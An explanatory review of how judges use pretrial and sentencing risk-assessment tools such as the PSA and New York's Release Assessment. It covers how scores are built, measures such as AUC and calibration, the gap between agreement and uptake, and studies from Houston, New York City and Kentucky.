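# How judges use algorithmic recommendations, and how to evaluate the tools and their use

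## Risk scores, recommendations and what counts as uptake

In a growing number of courts, judges see the output of a formula or computer model before they decide. The output may be a score for the chance that a defendant will miss court, advice to release someone without bail or, in the newest systems, text from a language model. The judge makes the final decision and may ignore the output. A tool's effect therefore depends both on how good its output is and on whether judges decide differently because of it, and people easily confuse the two.

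Most of the research concerns three decisions in criminal justice. At a bail hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. At sentencing, a judge chooses the punishment. Later, a parole board may decide whether a prisoner leaves early. Courts are also trying software for legal research, summaries and drafting, including in civil cases, but the value of these tools is much harder to measure. Researchers can check whether a defendant turned up for a hearing, but no later event shows whether an award of damages was right. For that reason, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the field, uses criminal risk assessment as its test case. The "judge" in these studies is often a magistrate or a court commissioner, and "judge" here covers all of them.

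### From arrest to ruling

In a hypothetical case, police arrest a 21-year-old man for felony theft. (In US law, felonies are more serious crimes than misdemeanours.) He has one misdemeanour conviction and has never served a jail or prison sentence. A second misdemeanour charge is pending, and he missed a hearing in that case eight months ago, so the court issued a warrant.

Suppose a man is arrested in Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes most of Portland. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) describes what happens next. County staff posted in the jail look up his record and enter it into the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment instrument that uses a formula to turn facts about a person into scores for the chance of future events. Staff then find his scores on a grid drawn up by the county's own officials, which gives a recommended level of monitoring.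 They put that recommendation in a report for the judge, who rules at the man's first hearing, typically a day or so after the arrest. The county adopted the PSA in June 2023 largely because its previous instrument required an interview, which limited how many people staff could assess.

### How the points add up

The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from court records. The PSA scores the risk of three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest before the case ends, and a new arrest for a violent offence. The points tables are short and appear in full in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts in using the tool.

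| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Prior felony conviction | (same point) | 1 | (same point) |
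| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The invented defendant gets 4 points for missed court: one for the open charge, one for the conviction and two for the hearing he missed. A conversion table turns those 4 points into a score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. He gets 7 points for new arrest, which convert to a score of 5 out of 6. Three of those 7 points come from the open charge, which is still unproven. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 points and a score of 4 for new arrest. He has 2 points for violence, below the 4 needed for a violence flag.

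Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to automate this sum, to avoid human error, and to report the three results separately. Under the same organization's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff use only official adult records and nothing the person tells them. Two violent convictions from one incident count as two. A missed hearing counts only if the court acted on it, for instance by issuing a warrant, and doesn't count if the court withdrew the warrant the same day. So a score partly reflects past courts' decisions as well as the defendant's behavior.

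Most readers would not think of these tools as artificial intelligence. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most instruments in use rely on similar older methods, and that COMPAS, the commercial instrument at issue in a well-known Wisconsin appeal, also appears to calculate roughly a weighted sum. They found only one deployed system that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Evidence that machine learning would predict crime better is mixed, perhaps because there are few complex patterns to find in inputs as limited as age, charges and criminal history.

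### From score to advice

A score of 5 becomes a recommendation only when somebody decides what a court should do with people who score 5. For the PSA, local officials make that decision through the grid. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, describes a sample grid as what a jurisdiction wants to happen in a typical case. In Multnomah County, the grid ranges from release with no reporting to release with a weekly phone call and possibly one visit a month. Judges there don't use it to choose between release and detention.

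Elsewhere, the same scores have led to much more consequential recommendations. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendation to the court commissioner also covered cash bail, as Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Early users of the PSA commonly had this type of framework. In *Responsible Use of the PSA*, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now urges courts to drop it. The organization says no framework should recommend detention or money bail, or automatically raise a person's level because the charge is serious.

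That last point is contentious because the formula gives little weight to the current charge. A 30-year-old man with a clean record who is arrested for murder scores 1 on both scales and gets no flag, because a violent charge adds two points and the flag requires four. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* acknowledges the problem and notes that many jurisdictions add guidance for such cases. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore be rejecting the statistics, or may accept them but disagree with the local policy applied to them.

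### Discrimination, calibration and thresholds

Accuracy, the share of cases predicted correctly, is a poor test of a risk score. If 5% of defendants commit a new offence, a formula that predicts "no offence" for everybody is right 95% of the time but doesn't help a judge tell which defendants are more likely to offend.

Researchers more often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures discrimination, or how well the scores separate people who go on to miss court from people who don't. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues, which found values from 0.64 to 0.73 across six pretrial instruments. For nine sentencing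 instruments, a 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues found values from 0.42 to 0.82, with a narrower range of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people.

Recent local checks of the PSA gave results in or near that range. In Multnomah County, on 7,077 closed cases, Lovins and Magnuson found 0.633 for missed court and 0.658 for new arrest, though both fell below 0.6 for people facing felony charges. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, found 0.713 and 0.678 on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The verbal grades given to such numbers deserve some suspicion, because Lovins and Magnuson call 0.633 "acceptable", but it is on the border between poor and fair on the scale that Severson and colleagues use.

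The violence flag does much worse, with 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah County, Oregon, where officials had already decided to keep it from judges. In Multnomah County, 10.1% of the 485 flagged people had a new violent arrest (about 49 people), compared with 5.8% of the 6,592 people without a flag (about 382). Flagged people were therefore more likely to have a new violent arrest, but about nine in ten had none, and the flag missed nearly nine in ten of the people who did.

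A tool is well calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10% go on to do the thing predicted. Doubling every predicted risk would ruin a tool's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged, because the order of the people would stay the same. Few validation studies report calibration. The PSA gives a rank rather than a percentage, so each court has to find out what risk each rank represents. In New Mexico, 10% of people with the lowest score for missed court failed to appear, compared with 51.5% of those with the highest. In Oregon the figures were 14.5% and 43.2%, though the two studies covered different mixes of cases. In both places the rates for the top two scores were almost the same, so a judge who treats a 6 as much worse than a 5 is overestimating the difference.

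Even when a score is well calibrated, someone still has to choose a cutoff. We can use the New Mexico rates to estimate roughly what would happen if a court placed some restriction on everyone at or above a given score.

| Restrict at | People restricted | Of these, missed court | Of these, appeared | Unrestricted, missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and above | 1,714 | 868 | 846 | 1,791 |
| 4 and above | 2,914 | 1,308 | 1,606 | 1,351 |
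| 3 and above | 4,927 | 1,856 | 3,071 | 803 |

The fourth column counts false positives, people who are restricted although they would have come to court anyway. The last column counts false negatives. These counts are rough because courts had ordered supervision for 39% of these defendants, which may have changed what they did. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 restricts 440 more people who miss court and 760 more who don't. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hearing is and how burdensome the restriction is, a value judgment that data on defendants can't settle. A county that puts a threshold in its grid makes that judgment for every judge who follows the grid's recommendations.

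Comparisons between groups require a similar choice. If two groups have different recorded rates of misconduct, no tool can have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions for the two groups, except in very unusual cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that validation studies mostly check whether predictions are equally reliable, so the studies' generally reassuring results on race might look different if they compared error rates instead.

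### Three questions about a tool

Everything so far concerns predictive validity, one of three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do unaided, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A yes to one doesn't settle the others. A formula can predict fairly well but no better than judges, or predict much better than judges but leave their decisions unchanged because they ignore it.

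Comparing a tool with judges is hard, partly because they use different information. Judges see most of the recorded facts that the tool uses, but they also have private information, such as a relative's offer to drive the defendant to court, and a lot of noise, such as a sullen manner that may predict nothing.

Another problem, known as selective labels, is that a court learns whether defendants commit misconduct only if it releases them. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 60, and a quarter of them miss court. If she jailed the other 40 for reasons unrelated to risk, a quarter is a fair guess for them too. If she jailed them because she knew something the formula didn't, perhaps half would have missed court, and the true rate for that score is 35%. The court's records would look the same in both cases. Most validation studies don't correct for this. Severson and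 colleagues, for instance, set out to study only defendants whom courts had released. Researchers have partial remedies, most of which rely on strict and lenient judges receiving comparable cases.

Judges may not be trying to predict the same thing as the tool, or to predict at all. Sentencing judges weigh what the offender deserves and whether the punishment will deter others. Texas bail law tells magistrates to consider the nature of the offence and the future safety of the victim. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have judged it correctly and jailed the defendant for another reason, so counting every such decision as a prediction error overstates the tool's advantage over judges.

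### Agreement is not uptake

A tool can improve judges' decisions only if it changes them. Uptake is the change in decisions that seeing the tool's output causes. Courts can most easily produce the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the decision matches the recommendation, but this doesn't measure uptake because judges may have made the same decisions without the tool.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 bail cases. For each judge, the recommendation is release in 600 cases and money bail in 400. The table shows how many of each judge's rulings match the recommendation.

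| | Matches, release advised (of 600) | Matches, bail advised (of 400) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A, without the tool | 444 | 246 | 69% |
| Judge A, with the tool | 450 | 250 | 70% |
| Judge B, without the tool | 300 | 200 | 50% |
| Judge B, with the tool | 450 | 250 | 70% |

With the tool in place, both judges agree with the recommendation in 70% of cases and override it in the other 30%. But Judge A's uptake is only one percentage point, because she already agreed with the formula in most cases and mostly continued to differ from it in the rest. Judge B's uptake is 20 points. An administrator who saw only the rows with the tool would conclude that both judges rely on it heavily. A third judge who released every defendant without ever opening a report would still agree with the recommendation in 60% of cases.

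The one-point figure is also net. If the tool moved 40 of Judge A's decisions towards the recommendation and 30 away from it, the table would look the same. The two judges' average uptake, 10.5 points, describes neither of them. Differential uptake is this kind of variation between judges, courts or kinds of defendant.

Researchers can't observe how a judge would have ruled in the same hearing without the tool, so they need a comparison. They can use the same court before it adopted the tool, a similar court that never had it or, best of all, hearings where the score was randomly withheld, as in Dane County. Promotional claims often lack such a comparison. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research cites a study in which judicial officers "usually make decisions consistent with" a grid's guidelines, but this describes agreement and could be true even if every judge in the court were like Judge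 A. Judges may never open a language-model assistant, so for these tools uptake has to cover whether judges use them as well as any change in rulings.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Real judges, like Judge A and Judge B, start from different habits. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 legal settlement, most people arrested there for misdemeanours are released soon after booking. Those in certain categories, including domestic violence and repeat drink-driving, go before a magistrate, who either grants a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or sets a secured bond, which does. The data cover 22,361 such decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025.

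The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with small decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about things such as age, past warrants and type of charge. About 18% of the decisions fitted none of the good trees for that magistrate. The team read the paperwork in 100 of these cases and traced every one to a form error, a record from outside the county or a detail that the magistrate knew and the database lacked, so private information explains much of the mismatch. With such cases excluded, a tree of at most five levels reproduced at least 85% of each magistrate's decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

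However, the trees differed a good deal between magistrates. Age mattered for all 21, but some gave weight to homelessness or sex and others hardly did. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for two of the magistrates produced opposite results 94% of the time.

To check this against actual rulings, the team matched each sampled case with a similar one before the same magistrate and a similar one before a colleague. The rulings agreed in about 76% of pairs decided by the same magistrate and about 55% of pairs decided by different magistrates. Individual magistrates' consistency with themselves mostly ranged from 60% to 80%, and their agreement with colleagues from 50% to 60%.

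Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all the cases, so two rulings drawn at random would match about 71% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues are therefore too quick to call the 55% close to random guessing. The right benchmark for their matched pairs may be lower than 71%, since they gave every pair of magistrates equal weight regardless of caseload, but it is not 50%. The gap between 76% and 55% is a more reliable result, though it should also be discounted somewhat. Removing the decisions that fitted no tree makes each magistrate look more consistent than he or she was. The magistrates' caseloads also differed somewhat, so some of the "similar" cases before a colleague may have been less similar than they appeared.

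These magistrates diverged this much even though the county's pretrial staff send them a report on each defendant, with a recommendation for or against a personal bond. If the county gave all 21 a new score, it would mostly match what some of them already do, and they would show high agreement but little uptake. Others would have to change their habits or override the score often. To tell which magistrates changed, evaluators need a record of how each one ruled before the score was introduced.

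## New York City: testing an algorithm on past bail decisions

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known comparison of bail judges with an algorithm. The researchers built a model from records of New York City arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, then compared the choices it would have made with those judges had already made. The study can show how well judges predicted and what a court might gain from better predictions. It provides no evidence on whether judges would use the model's predictions, because no judge saw them.

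New York was a good place to test the algorithm. Judges there ruled on release in 758,027 cases during those five years. State law requires them to choose the terms that will bring the defendant back to court, and they may not jail someone as a danger to the public. The main outcome to predict was therefore failure to appear. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for this, so its headline crime figures measure missed hearings.

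The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. A computer fits a small tree to the data, fits another to the remaining errors, and repeats this many times, then adds the trees' outputs to get one predicted risk. The inputs were facts on file at the hearing, such as the current charge, the defendant's record and earlier missed hearings. The researchers included age but no other personal characteristics, such as race. They trained the model on one part of the records and tested it on another. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study, they also simplified the judge's decision to jail or release, ignoring bail amounts.

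### Lenient and strict judges

The main obstacle was that the records don't show whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, a problem known as selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved it by using the fact that some judges release many more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 100 comparable cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. The strict judge jails ten more people, which prevents three people from missing court.

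The algorithm ranks the 90 people the lenient judge released by predicted risk. Moving the ten riskiest to jail on paper leaves 80 released, the same number as for the strict judge. The court knows whether those ten people missed court, because the lenient judge released all of them. If six of them did, then 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 15 of the 80 people the strict judge released.

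| | Released, of 100 | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm jails the 10 riskiest | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then algorithm jails the 4 riskiest | 86 | 15 |

The last row compares how many people must be jailed to reach the same number of missed court appearances. If three of the four riskiest people would miss court if released, the algorithm could match the strict judge's 15 by jailing four more people instead of ten.

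Kleinberg and colleagues used real cases to compare judges, whom they sorted into five groups by leniency. The stricter judges could have prevented as many missed hearings while jailing only 48.2% as many additional people. The additional people they jailed came from across the range of predicted risk, rather than being the riskiest of those whom more lenient judges would have released.

The method works only if the two judges' cases are comparable. In New York, judges rotate through courtrooms and shifts, so among cases from the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month, which judge hears which case is close to random. The method doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done if released. It also accounts for the strict judge's private information, because whatever she learned in the courtroom affected her results.

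It does assume that she jailed the extra ten to stop people missing court. If she jailed some of them because their charges were serious, the table still shows that she prevented fewer missed hearings than she could have, but not that she predicted badly.

The winning policy in this test also combines a judge's decisions with the algorithm's. The judge picks the first ten people to jail, possibly using good private information, and the algorithm only adds to them. The test can show whether the algorithm would make better choices about whom to jail among people a judge released, but not about whom to release among people every judge jailed.

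### What the full simulation found

The study's most quoted numbers come from an exercise in which the algorithm re-ranked all defendants and decided every case. With the same number of people in jail, missed hearings would have fallen by up to 24.7%, from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. Alternatively, with no increase in missed hearings, the number of people in jail would have fallen by up to 41.9%, from roughly 26 to 15 per 100 defendants.

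The researchers couldn't observe outcomes for people whom judges had jailed and the algorithm would release, so they assumed these people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. If judges had good reasons for jailing them that weren't in the recorded data, this assumption is too optimistic and the estimated gains are too large. This matters most for the 41.9% figure, which depends on releasing many people whom judges had jailed. The lenient-judge comparison supports the conclusion that judges could have chosen better, but not the exact size of either figure.

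Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs that judges had useful private information. They trained another model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts, and the decisions it predicted were better than the ones judges actually made. So when judges departed from their usual pattern, their decisions got worse on average, as one would expect if a defendant's manner in court distracts judges more than it informs them. This test relies on assumptions about the people in jail. Because the result is an average, some judges could still have learned useful things at some hearings, as the magistrates in Houston appear to have done.

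The judges' errors were largest among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the people the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those they released missed court. They tended to treat high-risk people as low-risk when the current charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk when it was serious. For example, a judge might release someone arrested for shoplifting because the charge is minor, even though the person has missed six hearings and is likely to miss the next one.

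Judges may not have misread the risk in such cases. A judge may know that the shoplifter will probably miss court and still think it wrong to hold him in jail for weeks over a stolen coat. The researchers checked whether their gains came at the expense of other things judges might care about, and found that every category of crime they examined also fell, including violent crime. This finding addresses the worry that judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence, but not the objection that detention should be in proportion to the charge.

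The racial results depend on how the algorithm's ranking is used. Without constraints, the algorithm would have jailed a group that was 59.8% Black, compared with 57.3% for the judges. Race was not an input, but factors such as prior arrests can carry racial differences into a prediction. Missed hearings still fell by 24.6% when the researchers kept each group's share of the jailed population the same as under the judges, and by 23.0% when they made release rates equal across groups. So a court could in principle reduce racial disparities in detention and lose little of the reduction in missed hearings. However, equalizing release rates means using a different risk cutoff for each group, which would raise constitutional problems in an American court.

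### Could anything justify the judges' decisions?

Critics of the 2018 study can always reply that judges wanted something else or knew something more. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, turned that reply into a statistical test. He looked for judges whose decisions no plausible combination of aims and private information could explain. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, set out the method and results on the same New York records. (Ludwig was also one of the authors of the 2018 study.)

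The test starts from a judge who predicts accurately and jails people whose chance of missing court is above some cutoff. She chooses the cutoff, and may use different ones for younger and older defendants. But among people subject to the same cutoff, everyone she jails must be at least as risky as everyone she releases. Private information affects who is above the cutoff, but it can't reverse that order.

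Suppose a judge releases some defendants who look high-risk on paper, and 45% of them miss court. She also sees 100 defendants of the same age group and race who look low-risk. She jails 20 of these and releases 80, four of whom miss court. Nobody knows how many of the 20 would have missed court, but we can work out an upper limit from her more lenient colleagues' decisions. They released 95 of 100 comparable low-risk defendants, and five of the 95 missed court. Even if all five people they jailed would also have missed court, the total would be ten in 100. At that rate, at most ten of this judge's 100 low-risk defendants would miss court if she released them all. Four of the people she released did, so at most six of the 20 she jailed would have. That is 30%, compared with 45% of the high-risk defendants she released.

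She has therefore released people with a 45% risk and jailed people whose average risk was at most 30%, so no single cutoff fits both choices. The 30% already allows for the best use she could have made of any warning signs she spotted in the 20.

Rambachan and Ludwig ran this kind of test on the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. They divided defendants into ten bands of predicted risk and compared the bands. Between 12 and 14 judges failed at the usual 5% significance level, depending on which characteristics the researchers allowed to influence a judge's aims. About one of the 25 would be expected to fail by chance, and after a correction for this, between five and eight failed. The commonly quoted figure of "at least 20% of judges" means five of these 25, and isn't an estimate for all the city's judges. Passing the test doesn't show that a judge predicted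 well, because the range of what jailed people might have done if released is often wide, and a judge can make many mistakes and still pass.

The number of judges who failed rose to eight of the 25 when the test allowed them to be harsher on people facing felony charges, so general severity towards felonies doesn't explain the pattern. When the researchers counted rearrest as well as missed court, at least 64% of the judges failed. Judges are harder to fault for that result, because New York law doesn't direct them to prevent rearrest.

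For every judge who failed, the worst inconsistency involved the two lowest or two highest bands of risk. Within the six middle bands, all the judges' decisions passed. Judges treated very safe and very risky defendants as more alike than they were. For most of the judges who failed, the worst inconsistency also involved Black defendants.

The test allows for judges having private information, but it assumes that only a few recorded characteristics, such as age, race and the seriousness of the charge, affect how much a judge minds jailing someone. Everything else may affect only her prediction. But a mother with nobody to look after her children is more likely to miss a hearing, and a humane judge is also more reluctant to jail her. A judge who knowingly releases many such defendants could fail the test even if her predictions are accurate. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe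 their results as a joint test of the judges' predictions and of the assumption about judges' aims.

Even if some judges predict badly, handing all their decisions to an algorithm may not improve outcomes. Rambachan found that the effect depends on how a policymaker weighs a needless detention against a missed hearing. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the value of each policy can only be estimated as a range, and he compared the low ends of these ranges. For a broad middle band of weights, replacing all the decisions of judges who had failed the test either brought no improvement or made the low end worse. Replacing only their decisions on the safest and riskiest defendants did at least as well as leaving every decision to the judges.

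That fits the pattern of failures. In the middle of the range, where the recorded facts are less informative, judges may know useful things that the algorithm doesn't, and replacing them entirely would lose that knowledge. At the extremes, the record is much more informative, but judges underuse it. On this evidence, a court would benefit most from a tool that makes recommendations only in clear cases.

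### The tool that judges received

New York judges get a score from the Criminal Justice Agency, not from the research model. The agency, a nonprofit organization, has interviewed people before their first hearing and made recommendations to judges since the 1970s. The study therefore compared its model with judges who already had an older and simpler tool when they made their decisions between 2008 and 2013.

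In late 2019 the agency and the mayor's office introduced an updated version, the Release Assessment. It is connected to the research, since Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), who also co-wrote the 2018 study, thank the agency for supporting the University of Chicago Crime Lab's work on a New York City algorithm. But the tool differs from the published model in nearly every way that matters to a judge.

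| | Research model (2018) | Release Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Many decision trees added together | Points for seven factors |
| Information | Official records | Official records and an interview |
| Output | A predicted risk for each defendant | A score from 0 to 25 and one of three recommendations |
| Choice in view | Jail or release | Whether to release without conditions |
| Readers | Researchers | Judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer |

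A high score on the Release Assessment favours release because it means the defendant has a high chance of returning to court. The tool recommends release on recognizance (release on a promise to return, with no bail or supervision), "consider all options", or no release on recognizance. It never recommends jail, and a judge can follow a recommendation against release on recognizance by ordering supervised release. Everyone with 19 points or more is recommended for release on recognizance. For scores from 12 to 18, the recommendation can depend on whether the charge is a violent felony, another felony or a misdemeanour.

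The points system predicted fairly well on cases from 2022 and 2023, with an AUC of 0.796. The machine-learning model that Rambachan and Ludwig built from the older records had an AUC of 0.693. These figures suggest that New York gave up little, if any, accuracy by choosing a seven-factor tool whose score a judge can add up by hand. They don't prove that the tool predicts better than machine learning, because they come from different periods, under different bail laws, and for different groups of released defendants.

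### How decisions matched the advice

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025), a report from the Data Collaborative for Justice research centre, compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants, while judges granted it to 63%.

When the tool recommended release, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. In another 41% of those violent felony cases they set bail or ordered detention, and in the remaining 29% they chose supervised release. When the tool advised against release on recognizance, judges agreed far more often in felony cases (96% of violent and 89% of nonviolent ones) but less often in misdemeanour cases (75%).

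Judges' agreement with the recommendation also varied with the score, even among defendants with the same recommendation. The table shows the share of defendants recommended for release on recognizance who received it.

| Score | Violent felony | Nonviolent felony | Misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39% | 71% | 95% |
| 23–24 | 29% | 54% | Over 70% |
| 21–22 | 17% (19–22 together) | 42% | Over 70% |
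| 19–20 | 17% (19–22 together) | 37% | Over 70% |

Within each column, judges released people with better scores more often. They may have used the score, or they may have looked at the same warrants and convictions and reached a similar view. Goh and colleagues conclude that judges "overrated" criminal history and unstable housing, because these lowered the chance of release even among people the tool recommended releasing. But within that group, people with those problems also tend to have lower scores, and people with lower scores miss more hearings. A judge who weighed each factor exactly as the tool does, but required a higher chance of attendance for release, would produce the same pattern.

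The differences across the columns are harder to explain that way. Among people with a perfect score, judges released 95% of those facing misdemeanour charges on recognizance, compared with 39% of those facing violent felony charges. Yet a violent charge isn't associated with worse attendance in New York. Of the people the tool recommended for release and judges released, 92% of those facing violent felony charges attended every hearing, slightly more than the 90% for the whole group. Judges chose which of them to release, so those who stayed in jail might have attended less often, but the gap in release rates is very large. This gap resembles the older finding that judges give too much weight to the current charge.

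Again, judges may not have been predicting attendance at all. Under New York's statute, the purpose of bail is to secure the defendant's return to court, but judges must also consider a list of factors. Since 2022, these have included whether the alleged offence caused serious harm and whether the defendant has a history of using or possessing guns. Judges followed release recommendations in 48% of violent assault cases but only 11% of violent felony cases involving firearms. They probably did not think that people facing gun charges were so much less likely to return to court.

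The boroughs differed most in how often judges followed release recommendations for nonviolent felonies. Judges followed them in 72% of these cases in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but only 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For violent felonies, the rate varied only from 27% to 33%, and was lowest in the Bronx and Manhattan. Across all charges, after adjusting for differences in the cases, Goh and colleagues found that Bronx judges were 11 percentage points more likely than Staten Island judges to follow a release recommendation, and Brooklyn judges were nine points more likely.

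Outside violent felony cases, Bronx judges released more people than judges in other boroughs did, whatever the tool recommended. When it advised against release on recognizance, they granted it anyway in a third of nonviolent felony cases and half of misdemeanour cases, a higher share than in any other borough. Their decisions therefore don't show that they trusted the tool more. Each borough also has its own district attorney, whose policy on requesting bail may influence judges there.

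Judges in Queens agreed with the tool's release recommendations less often in 2023 than in 2021, although the tool stayed the same. Agreement fell from 38% to 27% for violent felonies, from 50% to 40% for other felonies and from 86% to 78% for misdemeanours. Citywide, the declines were between one and four percentage points.

The tool's recommendations also differed much less by race than judges' decisions did. Among defendants facing violent felony charges, it recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. Of those it recommended for release, judges released 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. Adjusting for charge, record, borough and other factors reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to nine. Release rates that are equal in a simulation may be unequal in court if judges follow the tool's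 advice more often for one group than for another.

Goh and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether judges considered the recommendations at all. All these figures are agreement rates, and the study has no comparable cases in which judges lacked the tool. They recommend training judges in the science behind the tool. That would help if judges disagree with it because they don't know how well it predicts, but not if it's because they care about something other than attendance.

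### Why the simulation was not a forecast

The simulated gains come entirely from cases in which the algorithm and the judge disagree. A court gets those gains only if judges follow the algorithm in these cases, and the simulation assumes they always do. Rambachan and Ludwig make the same assumption when they compare judges with a statistical rule, and they call it a thought exercise.

The gains from an algorithm don't simply shrink in proportion when judges follow only some of its recommendations. Suppose judges jail 260 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would release 100 of those 260, 10% of whom would miss court, and jail 100 people the judges released, 50% of whom would miss court. If judges follow every recommendation, 40 fewer people miss court and the jail population stays the same. If they ignore the algorithm, nothing changes, even though their decisions match its recommendations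 in 800 of the 1,000 cases.

If judges follow the algorithm's advice in 80 of the 100 cases where it recommends jail, but in only 20 of the 100 where it recommends release, the court jails 60 more people than before. That breaks the promise of "no change in detention". If the cases in which judges comply are typical, 38 fewer people miss court, which is almost the full benefit. If judges instead follow 20 of the jail recommendations and 80 of the release recommendations, the court jails 60 fewer people than before, but only two fewer people miss court. To predict the result, a court has to know which advice its judges will take, and in which cases. It can't learn this from the records of 2008 to 2013, because no judge in them was responding to the algorithm.

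The results may also depend on when judges override the algorithm. Partial compliance could lead to better decisions than full compliance if judges override mainly because they have information that the algorithm doesn't use. But if they override mainly when the charge sounds alarming, they will keep making errors that the algorithm could have corrected.

The city's actual tool, the Release Assessment, would not have carried out the simulated policy. The simulation kept the detention rate the same and changed who was detained, while the city's tool recommends release for nearly everyone and detention for no one. Judges also can no longer jail many of the high-risk defendants on minor charges whom the 2018 model would have detained, because a reform that took effect in 2020 ended bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies.

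The effect of the Release Assessment itself is hard to isolate in New York's later records. The city introduced it in late 2019, just before the bail reform and a few months before the pandemic disrupted the courts, so any before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of all three. Even with the same tool in use, the share of violent felony cases with a release recommendation in which judges granted release fell from 44% in early 2020 to 33% by the last quarter of that year.

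## Kentucky: what a default recommendation changed in bail decisions

Researchers can isolate the effect of a recommendation more easily in Kentucky than in New York. Kentucky's courts had used risk predictions in some form since 1976, and in June 2011 a new law added a recommendation about how judges should act on them. The formula behind the predictions stayed the same, so better predictions can't explain any change in judges' decisions after the law.

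### The phone call and the new law

When police book someone into a Kentucky jail, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the person, works out a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The defendant isn't on the call. The judge hears about the charges and the alleged incident and, within a few minutes, decides mainly whether the defendant must put up money to be released. "Lenient bail" here means release without that requirement. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so people who can't raise the money can't use a bondsman. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

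In 2011 the score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Officers told judges the level but not the points.

The invented 21-year-old arrested for theft would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for his misdemeanour conviction and 2 for his missed hearing, assuming that the theft charge is in the lowest class of felony, which adds nothing. If he couldn't show that he had lived at a local address for the past year, he would get 2 more, for a total of 13, and the judge would hear "moderate". If he also couldn't show that he had a job or other means of support, he would reach 14, and the judge would hear "high".

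House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of growth in the number of people behind bars. It recommended lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. It also made the risk level a compulsory part of the call. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

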